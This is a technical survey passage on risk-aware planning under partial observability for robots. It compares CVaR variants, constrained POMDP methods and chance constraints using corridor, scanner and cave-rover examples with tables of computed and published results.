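### A look that changes nothing

Suppose the detour is closed and the robot has to take the corridor, where there is a drop with probability 0.1 and a fall costs 100. Before entering, it can take a free look and learn for certain whether there is a drop. It must enter whatever it sees, so it falls in 10% of trips whether it looks or not.

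The table gives the score under each objective at $\alpha = 0.1$, without discounting. The last column replaces the perfect look with the scanner from the first section, which misses 30% of drops and reports "gap" on 10% of clear floors. The figures are new calculations from the published definitions of these measures, since the original papers don't make this comparison.

| Objective | No look | Perfect look | Noisy scan |
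|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Per-step CVaR | 100 | 10 | 46 |
| Iterated CVaR | 10 | 100 | 43.75 |
| Static CVaR of realised costs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Static CVaR of belief-averaged costs | 10 | 100 | 43.75 |
| Probability of a fall | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Expected cost, static CVaR of realised costs and the probability of a fall depend only on how often each outcome happens. The look doesn't change those frequencies, so it has no value under these three scores. The other three scores also depend on what the robot believes when it enters.

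Per-step CVaR penalizes the uncertainty that remains when the agent acts. It scores blind entry on the worst tenth of the belief, which consists entirely of drops, but averages over what a look might show. Iterated CVaR instead penalizes the uncertainty that an observation will resolve. It averages the cost of blind entry, but scores a look on the worst tenth of the beliefs that could follow, and a drop is certain in all of them.

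A per-step CVaR planner would therefore accept a cost of up to 90 for an observation that can't improve its outcome, and an iterated CVaR planner would accept a cost of up to 90 to avoid the same observation. Longer tasks can increase these amounts. In the row of ten cells with exactly one drop, the robot has to cross every cell and is certain to fall. Per-step CVaR gives the crossing a score of 1,000 if the robot crosses blind and 100 if it first learns which cell has the drop, so the planner would accept a cost of up to 900 for that knowledge.

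*Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) criticises limits on failure probability because they average over future observations and so ignore how the robot's beliefs might vary with those observations. It proposes requiring that, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, every future belief gives at least a probability $\delta$ of being safe. In the corridor, this rule can favour either blind entry or entry after a look, depending on $\delta$ and $\epsilon$. With $\delta = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, it allows blind entry but forbids entry after a look, because 10% of looks lead to a belief that is certainly unsafe. With $\delta = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it allows only entry after a look.

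### Why per-step CVaR rewards certainty

If $p$ is the probability of a drop, the per-step CVaR of entering at $\alpha = 0.1$ is

$$c_\alpha(p) = \min(1000p,\; 100)$$

This function is concave because it rises in a straight line until $p = 0.1$ and is flat after that. The same holds for any action, because Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula takes the minimum of expressions linear in the belief, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. The beliefs an observation might produce average out to the belief before it, so the average of a concave function over them is never higher than its value at the original belief. For a fixed action, an observation can therefore lower the expected per-step CVaR but never raise it.

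Pariente and Indelman prove the corresponding inequality, which they call the law of total CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X \mid \mathcal{F})\big]$$

Here $X$ is a cost and $\mathcal{F}$ is the information the robot will have when it incurs the cost. In the corridor with a perfect look, the left side of the inequality is 100 and the right side is 10. Pariente and Indelman use it to bound a policy's score from recorded episodes, not to work out what an observation is worth.

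The corridor is also a counterexample to their remark that the gap between the upper and lower bounds is zero when beliefs are fully informative. After a perfect look the beliefs are fully informative, but the upper bound is still 100, while the lower bound is 10, which matches the true score.

Subtracting the expected cost, $100p$, from the per-step CVaR leaves an extra charge for uncertainty:

$$c_\alpha(p) - 100p = \begin{cases} 900p & \text{if } p \le 0.1 \\ 100(1-p) & \text{if } p > 0.1 \end{cases}$$

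The penalty is 0 when the robot is certain either way and peaks at 90 when $p = 0.1$. A per-step CVaR planner therefore minimises expected cost plus a penalty for uncertainty.

Some researchers penalise uncertainty on purpose. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues introduced ρ-POMDPs, in which the reward can depend on the whole belief, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*. They intended them for tasks such as surveillance, where the aim is to know something rather than to act on it. A typical reward is the negative of entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Entropy penalises all uncertainty, including uncertainty about which of two harmless rooms the robot is in, whereas per-step CVaR penalises only uncertainty that affects the cost of the robot's action.

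Araya-López and colleagues prove that if the reward is convex in the belief, the value of the best plan is convex too. Equivalently, a concave cost gives a concave value. So a per-step CVaR planner that calculates exactly is never worse off for getting a free observation, even in a long plan, although neither paper draws this conclusion.

The connection also helps with computation. With finitely many states, per-step CVaR is the minimum of a finite set of linear functions, at most one for each distinct cost. Araya-López and colleagues show that standard exact solvers need only small changes to handle such rewards. For online planning, *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* presents a version of POMCP for ρ-POMDPs and proves that it converges. An engineer could start from this version to use per-step CVaR with POMCP.

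Iterated CVaR responds to the same spread of beliefs in the opposite way. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that a more informative observation spreads beliefs more widely and lowers every concave measure of uncertainty on average. But iterated CVaR takes the worst tail of those beliefs' values, and if the robot is going to enter regardless, a wider spread can only make that tail worse.

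### When the look can trigger the detour

Suppose the detour is open again at a cost of 15. After a perfect look, the robot enters the corridor if it is clear and takes the detour if there is a drop. The table gives the best score with and without the look, calculated from the definitions at $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Objective | Best without the look | With the look | Does the robot look? |
|---|---|---|---|
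| Expected cost | 10 (enter) | 1.5 | Yes |
| Per-step CVaR | 15 (detour) | 1.5 | Yes |
| Iterated CVaR | 10 (enter) | 15 | No |
| Static CVaR of realised costs | 15 (detour) | 15 | Indifferent |
| Probability of a fall | 0 (detour) | 0 | Indifferent |

Iterated CVaR gives the worst result. The robot turns down a free look that would have prevented every fall, enters blind and falls in 10% of trips. It makes this choice whenever the probability of a drop and the risk level are both below 0.15, the ratio of the detour's cost to the cost of a fall. In these cases entering blind also has a lower average cost than the detour, so the robot refuses to look when the average cost does not reveal the danger.

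The robot stops refusing to look if it would take the detour without looking, because looking then can't make its score worse. If a fall costs 1,000, for example, looking and not looking both score 15. Delaying the cost of a fall until the robot has observed it also helps, because entering without looking then scores 100.

The published tests don't show this problem clearly. In LightDark, POMCPOW with iterated CVaR had the fewest obstacle hits of all six planners. The robot gets a reading at every step, so it can only choose how accurate its readings are. Pariente and Indelman don't report how much time the robot spent near the beacons.

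At $\alpha = 0.1$, static CVaR of realised costs is the same with or without the look, because the worst tenth of trips with the look are all detours. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the look would lower the score from 15 to 7.5. An engineer can break the tie at $\alpha = 0.1$ by using expected cost as a second criterion.

When the detour is open, per-step CVaR no longer rewards useless certainty. The planner would accept a cost of up to 13.5 for the look, compared with 8.5 under expected cost. But an expected-cost planner that assigns a cost of 1,000 to a fall would also accept 13.5, since the two planners make the same choices when the detour costs less than a fall.

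The distortion returns when the robot will enter even if it sees a drop. Suppose the detour costs 150 and the look costs 60. The per-step CVaR planner looks first, because it scores that at 60 + 10 = 70 and entering without looking at 100. It then enters regardless of what it sees, so the look raises its expected cost from 10 to 70 and prevents no falls. If the look is free, the distortion does no harm. Engineers should check for the distortion on urgent errands, where every alternative is worse than the hazard.

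Per-step CVaR doesn't always make an observation worth more, either. In the first section's scan example, where the probability of a drop starts at 25%, the noisy scan is worth 3.75 to an expected-cost planner. The per-step CVaR planner enters only if that probability is below 1.5%, so it takes the detour after either reading, and a single scan is worth nothing to it. If the scanner's errors are independent, the planner needs three "floor" readings in a row before it enters.

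A reward for certainty may be useful when the planner can't search far ahead. If information gathered now prevents a collision in five steps, an expected-cost planner that searches only two steps ahead doesn't count that benefit. Per-step CVaR can favor looking earlier if the next few actions also have uncertain costs. Both per-step CVaR planners searched only two steps ahead on LightDark, so this effect may have contributed to their results, but the paper doesn't test it.

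### Information aversion in decision theory

A free observation never makes an expected-cost planner worse off, because the planner can always ignore it and act as it would have otherwise. *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* attributes the general result to a 1967 theorem by I. J. Good. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued that, conversely, anyone who violates the independence assumption will refuse free information in some situation.

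The blocked-junction example shows how Wakker's argument applies to static CVaR. The robot can either commit to a plan now or first find out whether its usual route is blocked. Committing to the corridor has a CVaR of 40. If the robot finds out first, it will switch to the long way at a blockage, and that plan has a worse CVaR of 50 when evaluated from the start. A robot that can predict its own later choice would therefore rather commit without finding out.

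Wakker regards this as an argument for independence. Mark Machina replied in 1989 that the refusal also depends on assuming consequentialism, which here means that the robot's later choices ignore past risks. Bäuerle and Ott's method drops this assumption by tracking the cost so far, so learning about the blockage does not harm their robot.

Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, pointed out that a person who violates the independence axiom need not refuse information in every situation. In the same commentaries, David Kelsey described someone who declines a test for a gene that causes death at around 40 because they don't want to live with the knowledge. Wakker answered that if the result affects neither the person's actions nor their wellbeing, they should be indifferent to the test. Dread does make a person worse off, and a model can include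 it as a term in the cost function. A robot's cost function has no such term unless its owner adds one, so Kelsey's example is a poor defence of iterated CVaR.

*On the Nonexistence of Blackwell's Theorem-Type Results with General Preference Relations* (Safra and Sulganik, 1995) shows that for many kinds of additional information, some decision maker would reject it. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) argues that if a form of risk avoidance defended by the philosopher Lara Buchak is rational, then avoiding evidence can be commendable. A reader could take that as a defence of avoiding evidence or as a reason to doubt that form of risk avoidance.

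Schlee (1991), in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, found that even without independence, an agent never refuses perfect information if it satisfies consequentialism and a weak dominance condition, and values options with the same distribution of outcomes equally. The junction example is consistent with this because learning that the route is blocked still leaves the robot unsure about the drop.

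A planner using iterated CVaR can refuse even a perfect observation because the measure violates the last of Schlee's conditions. In the forced corridor, looking and not looking lead to the same distribution of outcomes, but iterated CVaR scores looking at 100 and not looking at 10. Per-step CVaR violates the same condition in the other direction, so it can differ from expected cost without ever making a planner refuse a free observation.

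Applying CVaR to the immediate cost as well partly repairs iterated CVaR. In the forced corridor, the combined measure gives 100 with or without a perfect look, but a noisy scan can still raise the score. If the probability of a drop is 5%, the score is 50 without a scan. With the scan, 13% of readings are "gap", and a "gap" reading raises the probability of a drop to about 27%. The worst tenth of beliefs then all have a CVaR of 100, so the useless scan doubles the score.

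A theorem by Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer limits any such repair. Suppose a risk measure must depend only on the distribution of the total cost, so that useless observations have no value, and be time-consistent, so that plans don't reverse. According to *Dynamic risk measures* (2010), entropic risk with constant risk aversion is the only measure that meets both requirements, under some technical conditions. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) notes that the theorem assumes an infinite horizon. Nested measures such as iterated CVaR are time-consistent but depend on more than the distribution of the total cost, and *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) warns that their values can depend on the order in which rewards arrive.

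With $\beta = 0.01$, entropic risk scores the forced corridor at 15.9 whether the planner takes no look, a perfect look or a noisy scan. With the detour open, a perfect look lowers the score from 15 to 1.6. Free information never worsens the score because entropic risk is expected utility with an exponential utility function, so Good's theorem applies. This holds only if the planner applies entropic risk to realised costs. If it averages each cost over the belief first, the forced corridor scores 10 without a look and 15.9 with one, so the planner again prefers not to look.

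## Limits on expected cost

The measures in the previous sections put danger and ordinary costs into one score. A constrained POMDP keeps them apart. The planner maximises expected reward, while a ceiling $\hat c$ limits the expected total of a separate cost:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(b_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(b_t,a_t)\Big] \le \hat c$$

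Here $R(b,a)$ and $C(b,a)$ are the reward and cost of an action, averaged over the belief. For the corridor, an engineer could treat the detour as a reward of −15 and a fall as a cost of 100. A limit of 5 on expected cost then allows up to a 5% chance of a fall, and the engineer doesn't have to decide how many detours a fall is worth.

A limit on expected cost can greatly reduce cost for a modest loss of reward. In a grid problem from *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), a near-optimal plan without a limit had a reward of 3.898 and a cost of 1.302. With a limit of about 0.692, the reward fell by 12% to 3.426 and the cost fell by almost half to 0.684.

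### A price that the search adjusts

Online planners usually enforce the limit on expected cost with a multiplier $\lambda$. For any fixed $\lambda$, the problem is an ordinary POMDP with reward $R - \lambda C$. The planner then has to find the right $\lambda$, which acts as the penalty an engineer would otherwise tune by hand.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, built this into POMCP. Their planner, CC-POMCP, keeps an average reward $Q_R$ and an average cost $Q_C$ for every action in the tree. Simulations favour actions with a high $Q_R - \lambda Q_C$, plus the usual exploration bonus. After each simulation, the planner updates the price:

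$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + s_n\,[\,Q_C(h_0,a) - \hat c\,]\big)$$

Here $h_0$ is the root, $a$ is the action that currently looks best there, and $s_n$ is a step size. The Lagrange multiplier rises when the expected cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

The scan example has a 25% chance of a drop and three sensible plans:

| Plan | Expected detour cost | Expected fall cost |
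|---|---|---|
| Enter without scanning | 0 | 25 |
| Scan, enter only after "floor" | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Take the detour | 15 | 0 |

Suppose the limit on expected fall cost is 5. When the weight on fall cost is below 1.5, the best plan has an expected fall cost of at least 7.5, so the weight increases. When the weight is above 1.5, the best plan is the detour, which has no fall cost, so the weight decreases. It settles at 1.5, where the scanning plan and the detour tie and a fall counts as 150.

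At this penalty, the robot does best by mixing the two plans. If it follows the scanning plan two-thirds of the time and otherwise takes the detour, its expected fall cost is exactly 5 and its expected detour cost is 7.5, half that of always taking the detour. Mixing the plans this way gives the owner a 5% failure rate, which no fixed penalty could do in this example. This is why optimal policies for constrained POMDPs may randomise.

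An optimal policy needs at most one such randomisation for each ceiling. CC-POMCP finds actions whose cost-penalised values are nearly equal and solves a small linear program to determine how often to take each. Lee and colleagues compared it with a simpler search that blocks any action whose estimated cost exceeds the ceiling. They warn that blocking can be too conservative. In the scan example, it would leave only the detour.

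CC-POMCP's cost estimates, like POMCP's value estimates, include exploratory moves. The Lagrange multiplier that weights cost against reward therefore depends partly on actions that the robot would never carry out. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) calls this detrimental when the constraint is about safety.

### Averaging inside the constraint

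The robot in the scan example takes a 7.5% chance of a fall on two trips out of three, and the third trip brings the average down to 5%. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) uses a rover in a cave to show that a constrained planner can likewise offset a high risk after one observation with a low risk after another.

Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks has a cost of 10. The ceiling is 5. On its way to the tunnel, the rover gets a reading that is correct 80% of the time. After a "rocky" reading, the probability of rocks is 0.8 and entering has an expected cost of 8. After a "not rocky" reading, the expected cost is 2. The two readings are equally likely, so a plan to enter after either one has an expected cost of

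$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$$

This plan just meets the ceiling and earns 12. In the simplified version that Ho and colleagues analyse, heading for tunnel B at the start also has a cost of 5 but earns only 10. The optimal plan is therefore to enter tunnel A whatever the reading is. Half the time, the rover drives into a tunnel with an expected cost of 8, although it has a safer option that would meet the ceiling.

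Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". It comes from the definition of the problem, so a better search wouldn't prevent it. Forbidding randomisation wouldn't help either, because the rover's plan is already deterministic.

Whether this behaviour is a fault depends on the purpose of the limit. An owner with hundreds of rovers who cares only about average wheel damage should prefer the plan, since it earns 12 instead of 10 for the same average cost. But the constraint is wrong if the owner meant that no rover should knowingly take on an expected cost above 5.

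### Why replanning changes the plan

After the "rocky" reading, the rover has incurred no cost, so an online planner that keeps the original ceiling still allows an expected cost of up to 5. Entering tunnel A now has an expected cost of 8. The planner no longer averages this with the lower expected cost after a favourable reading, so the rover turns away.

This makes the rover more careful, but the rover wastes its initial approach. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the replanning rover earned an average of 6.12, whereas it would have earned 10 by heading for tunnel B at the start. The robot in the locked-door example likewise sets out to enter the corridor and turns back at the open door.

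Whether the rover enters depends on how the planner updates its ceiling between searches, and the CC-POMCP paper gives two different rules. In the text, the new ceiling is the cost that the old plan predicted for the branch the robot has reached. That would be 8 after the "rocky" reading, so the rover would enter as planned. In the pseudocode, the new ceiling is the old one minus the cost of the step just taken, and it isn't adjusted for the observation. The ceiling would stay at 5, so the rover would turn away.

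The pseudocode's rule can also produce strange behaviour in the scan example. If the coin toss selects the scanning plan, the ceiling on expected cost rises from 5 to 7.5 to account for trips on which the robot takes the detour. This ceiling limits how often the robot can enter after each reading. After a "floor" reading, entering has an expected cost of 10, so the robot enters only 75% of the time. After a "gap" reading, the expected cost is 70, but the robot still enters about 11% of the time. Overall it still falls on 5% of trips, but its average detour cost rises from 7.5 to 9.1.

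### A limit at every reachable belief

Ho and colleagues' repair is to apply the ceiling at every belief the plan could reach, not only at the start. The robot begins with an allowance $d_0 = \hat c$ and updates it after every step:

$$d_{t+1} = \frac{d_t - C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

At each belief, the expected cost of the rest of the plan must not exceed the current allowance. The planner updates this allowance in the same way that Bäuerle and Ott update the threshold in static CVaR, except that the costs here are averages over the belief.

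In the cave, the allowance is still 5 after a "rocky" reading, so entering tunnel A, which then has an expected cost of 8, is ruled out. The plan to enter tunnel A whatever the reading is no longer allowed, and the best remaining plan is to head for tunnel B at the start.

The recursive limit has two useful consequences, both of which Ho and colleagues prove:

- If any plan meets the limit, there is an optimal plan that doesn't randomise. A coin toss can't make an unacceptable action acceptable, because the limit also applies after the coin has landed. The robot may as well take whichever permitted action has the highest expected reward.
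- The problem satisfies Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any point the robot reaches. A robot that carries its allowance forward therefore has no reason to change its plan when it searches again.

In the scan example with a ceiling of 5, the robot cannot enter under the recursive limit even after a "floor" reading, because the expected cost would be 10. It therefore always takes the detour and never falls, but its detour cost is 15, compared with 7.5 under the ordinary constraint.

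The recursive limit can also give a robot a reason to avoid information, although Ho and colleagues don't discuss this. Without a sensor, the cave rover could enter tunnel A at an expected cost of 5, which is within the limit, and earn 12. With the sensor, the best permitted plan earns 10. A rover that could switch off its sensor would therefore score higher on its own objective by doing so, but it would drive over rocks on half of its trips.

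Discounting weakens the limit for distant hazards. With a discount of 0.95, an allowance of 5 grows to about 8.4 after ten steps without cost. If the rover reached tunnel A only after ten steps, the recursive limit would let it enter after a "rocky" reading.

### Tests of the recursive limit

Ho and colleagues compared their planner, ARCS, with CGCP, an established method for ordinary constrained POMDPs, and with a version of CGCP that replans at every step. All three had 300 seconds to plan, and the replanning version had 300 seconds for every action. The table gives the average reward and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the allowance fell below zero.

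| Task | CGCP | CGCP with replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tiger | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| RockSample, 7 rocks | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
| Tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

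CGCP's average cost was below the ceiling or within sampling error of it in every task, so it met the constraint it was designed for. The violations are of the recursive limit, which only ARCS tries to meet. They show how often a plan with an acceptable average cost takes the robot past its allowance. In Tunnels, a larger version of the cave, CGCP took the most rewarding tunnel 51% of the time even after observing rocks there.

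Replanning lowered CGCP's reward in every task except the largest RockSample, where the difference was within the margin of error. It reduced violations in most tasks but eliminated them only in the cave.

The recursive limit reduced reward by different amounts on different problems. ARCS lost almost no reward in RockSample with seven rocks but more than a third with eight. In Tunnels, its average cost was 0.44, less than half the permitted maximum of 1. Some of the lost reward may be due to the algorithm itself. On a RockSample problem with about 248,000 states, ARCS ran out of time and sent the robot straight to the exit. It also plans in advance instead of online, and it may never finish on some problems.

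*Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi et al., 2024) brought a similar idea to online search. CC-POMCP weights cost by a single Lagrange multiplier throughout the tree, but the best plan may need a high multiplier at first and a lower one later. Recursive dual ascent gives each node its own multiplier and adjusts it according to the cost still allowed there. The paper tests this on CC-POMCP and on CPOMCPOW, which extends POMCPOW with a Lagrange multiplier on cost.

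| Task | Violations, one price | Violations, local prices | Reward, one price | Reward, local prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 59% | 27% | −4.83 | −16.17 |
| LightDark | 10% | 2% | 30.31 | 28.00 |
| Spillpoint (carbon storage) | 80% | 90% | 3.90 | 3.93 |

With a single Lagrange multiplier, the average cost in Tiger was 0.66, well below the ceiling of 0.9, yet most runs ended with a total cost above the ceiling. Local multipliers halved these violations but lowered the reward considerably. In LightDark, the difference in reward between the two approaches was within the margin of error.

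Spillpoint allows no leaks, so a single high penalty weight is enough to guide the search, and the two versions differ by one run in ten. Local penalty weights also do not guarantee that the plan meets the limit when the search has to stop.

### Harm that the recursive limit still permits

A constrained POMDP averages cost twice, over the states in each belief and over the observations that might arrive. The recursive limit removes only the average over observations. If the ceiling is 10, the robot may still enter a corridor with a 10% chance of a drop, just as an expected-cost planner would. Ho and colleagues accept this because they consider a ban on any possible violation too conservative for a robot that is never certain of its state.

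The allowance also doesn't depend on what happened. When the robot enters a corridor that might have a drop, the planner deducts the expected cost of 10, whether or not the robot falls. A robot that knows it has just incurred a cost of 100 therefore has the same allowance as one that crossed safely. An engineer can change this by assigning the cost to the next step, once the robot has observed the fall. But the belief after a fall would then have an expected cost of 100 and an allowance of 10, so the recursive limit would forbid entering any such corridor.

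Ho and colleagues suggest combining their recursion with limits on probability or on a risk measure. Zhang and colleagues' CVaR-limited search already updates its remaining budget as costs accrue, but it is designed for agents that see the true state. Limiting the CVaR of the realised cost to 10, with $\alpha = 0.1$, would keep the robot out of the corridor.

### Limits that start afresh

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, November 2026) proposes another limit for agents that see the true state. After every history that could occur, the expected discounted cost from that point on must stay below a threshold set for the current state. Past costs don't count, so low costs early on can't offset high expected costs later.

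This avoids the growing allowance in Ho and colleagues' version. With a threshold of 5 at the tunnel entrance, an expected cost of 8 is too high however many steps the rover has already taken. But the agent can again meet the threshold by randomising. With the same threshold at the corridor, where entering has an expected cost of 10, it could toss a coin and enter half the time. Once it has entered, that past cost no longer counts towards the limit.

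The best policy may also require memory of past states. Gan and Mandal give an example in which an agent starts in one of two states and then moves to a third, where it can earn a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The cost threshold is 0 in one starting state and 1 everywhere else. An agent that remembers where it started can take the reward whenever it began in the state with threshold 1, while an agent that considers only its current state must always refuse it.

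Finding even a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Policies with memory are easier to find. Gan and Mandal's algorithm computes which pairs of expected reward and cost are achievable from each state, instead of storing an action for every history. The agent then carries a target pair from step to step. For a fixed discount, the running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and the policy may exceed each threshold by a small chosen margin.

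The only demonstration has four states and five actions. The method also requires a finite set of states, so it doesn't apply directly to a POMDP, where a robot can have infinitely many beliefs.

### Constrained tree searches on reach-avoid tasks

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, question whether one search should handle safety at all. For a robot that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe area, they divide the work among three components. A simple controller steers towards the goal. A function learned in advance directs the robot to places where it can work out its position. A safety filter then adjusts the commands to keep nearly all of the belief's particles out of the unsafe area.

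This layered controller was compared with CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, versions of POMCPOW and PFT-DPW that penalize cost. In the LightDark task, the most accurate position readings are at the edge of the unsafe area. In the Antenna task, the robot measures only its distance from an antenna. Each planner ran 100 times per task from random starting positions.

| Task and planner | Planning time step | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Both |
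|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark, CPOMCPOW | 1 | 72% | 69% | 40% |
| LightDark, CPOMCPOW | 0.1 | 52% | 86% | 47% |
| LightDark, CPFT-DPW | 1 | 90% | 35% | 35% |
| LightDark, CPFT-DPW | 0.1 | 66% | 79% | 56% |
| LightDark, layered | n/a | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Antenna, CPOMCPOW | 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Antenna, CPFT-DPW | 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Antenna, layered | n/a | 95% | 98% | 95% |

With a shorter time step, the tree searches stayed safe more often but reached the goal less often. They could react sooner, but the same number of steps covered less time, so they were less likely to find a plan that gathers information first. One sentence in the paper states this effect backwards.

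The gap is large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of limiting expected cost. The tree searches couldn't use the reach-avoid objective directly, so Vahs and colleagues based the reward on the distance to the goal and the cost on the distance to the unsafe area. A ceiling on this cost doesn't limit how often the robot enters that area. The search settings also came from an earlier paper on other tasks, while the layered controller was trained in each environment beforehand.

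Tests with components removed suggest that gathering information was as important as the safety filter. In LightDark, steering the average of the belief straight towards the goal succeeded in 51% of runs, about as often as the tree searches. Adding the safety filter made no difference. When the learned function was added without the filter, the robot reached the goal in every run but stayed safe in only 3% of them.

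Vahs and colleagues also ran the controller in real time, with 8,000 particles, on a floating platform that mimics weightlessness and finds its position by bumping into walls. The controller's formal guarantee is weaker than the results in the table because it covers only the interval between two measurements. With a 99% chance of staying safe in each interval, the guaranteed chance over 50 intervals is about 61%.

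## Limits on the probability of failure

Vahs and colleagues give a guarantee for each interval that limits how often the robot fails, regardless of the cost assigned to a failure. A chance constraint places the same kind of limit on a whole plan. The owner defines failure and sets its maximum probability. The planner then looks for the plan with the highest expected reward among those within the limit.

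### A 5% limit on falls

Moss and colleagues define a failure set $\mathcal{F}$, which contains every combination of state and action that counts as a failure. For the corridor it has one member, entering when there is a drop. The execution risk of a policy $\pi$ is the probability that the robot fails at least once when it follows $\pi$ from belief $b$. The chance constraint puts a ceiling $\Delta$ on it:

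$$\mathrm{er}(b,\pi) = P_\pi\big[(s_t,a_t) \in \mathcal{F} \text{ for some } t \mid b\big] \le \Delta$$

With a 5% limit on execution risk, the robot can't enter the corridor, where the risk is 10%, so it takes the detour. This limit doesn't require anyone to choose a numerical penalty for a fall. Before the scan, when the chance of a drop is 25%, the plan to enter only after a "floor" reading has an execution risk of 7.5%, so the robot again takes the detour. If it may choose between plans at random, it can mix the scanning plan with the detour, as it did under a limit of 5 on expected cost.

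The two limits agree here because the robot can fall only once and nothing is discounted. They can differ over a shift of 50 corridors, each with a 1% chance of a fall, where the expected cost of falls is 50 but the chance of at least one fall is about 39%. A limit on expected cost counts every fall, but a chance constraint counts only the first, so it gives a robot that has already fallen no reason to avoid falling again. But the chance constraint doesn't discount distant falls, so a drop 30 steps ahead counts as much as one at the entrance.

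### What a yes-or-no limit leaves out

Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of falling in each of two corridors. A fall costs 100 in the first and 10,000 in the second, and a detour costs 15. Under a 5% limit on the probability of failure, the robot may enter both corridors. The CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 10 for the first and 1,000 for the second, so a robot that minimises CVaR enters the first and takes the detour around the second.

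The limit also gives the planner no reason to reduce a risk that is already below it. Moss and colleagues remove the penalty for failure from the reward when they add the chance constraint. With a limit above 4%, a robot that plans this way would accept a 4% chance of a fall to avoid even the shortest detour. An engineer can prevent this by keeping a penalty in the reward, but then has to choose its size.

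Some failures also have no natural boundary. In the aircraft benchmark that Moss and colleagues use, a near midair collision is when two aircraft are within 50 metres of each other vertically at the moment of closest approach. A gap of 49 metres therefore counts the same as an actual collision, while a gap of 51 metres counts as a complete success. Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that a limit on probability can't distinguish a slight intrusion into an unsafe area from an extreme one. They suggest limiting the CVaR of the robot's distance outside the safe area.

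### Execution risk and survival in RAO\*

*RAO\** (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) derives execution risk for POMDPs and presents a search algorithm based on it. The derivation depends on the belief the robot should hold given that it hasn't failed yet.

Exactly one of the ten cells in the earlier row has a drop, so the first cell has a 10% chance of having it. If the robot survives that cell, the drop must be in one of the other nine, so the chance is 1 in 9 for the second cell. It keeps rising with each cell the robot survives, to 1 in 8 for the third and certainty for the last. A planner that didn't update its belief after each cell would use 10% every time and get the wrong total probability of failure.

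The algorithm therefore removes the failed states from the belief and rescales the rest before it looks ahead. In the form that Zhitnikov and Indelman give, where a failure is a property of the state, this leads to the recursion

$$\mathrm{er}(b,\pi) = r(b) + \big(1 - r(b)\big) \sum_o P(o \mid b^{\text{safe}}, a)\; \mathrm{er}(\bar b^{a,o}, \pi)$$

Here $r(b)$ is the probability that the current state is a failure, $b^{\text{safe}}$ is the belief without the failed states, and $\bar b^{a,o}$ is that belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. For the row of cells, the chance of surviving is 9/10 × 8/9 × … × 1/2 × 0 = 0, so the execution risk is 1, which is correct.

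The search repeats the following steps:

1. Find the best plan in the part of the tree explored so far, and pick a belief at its edge that still needs expanding.
2. Work out the beliefs that could follow each action there. Give each one an optimistic estimate of its future reward and an estimate of its future risk that is never too high.
3. Discard any action whose estimated risk already breaks the limit.
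4. Update the estimates back to the root. Stop when the best plan has no unexpanded beliefs.

To discard actions early, the search works out how much risk each branch may take. Suppose an action leads to observation $o$ with probability $P(o)$ among the runs that survive. The branch after $o$ can have a risk of at most

$$\frac{1}{P(o)} \Big[ \frac{\Delta - r(b)}{1 - r(b)} - \sum_{o' \ne o} P(o')\, \underline{\mathrm{er}}(o') \Big]$$

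where $\underline{\mathrm{er}}(o')$ is the low estimate of the risk on another branch. In the scan example with a 5% limit, a "floor" reading has probability 0.75. If the robot takes no risk after a "gap" reading, it may take a risk of 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%, after "floor". Entering has a risk of 10%, so the search discards it. With an 8% limit, the robot may take a risk of 10.7% after "floor" and can enter. That leaves a risk of 2% for the "gap" branch, where entering has a risk of 70%.

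Zhitnikov and Indelman note that an action that passes this test may still break the limit, because the estimates for the other branches can be too low. So the search has to check the actions that pass again.

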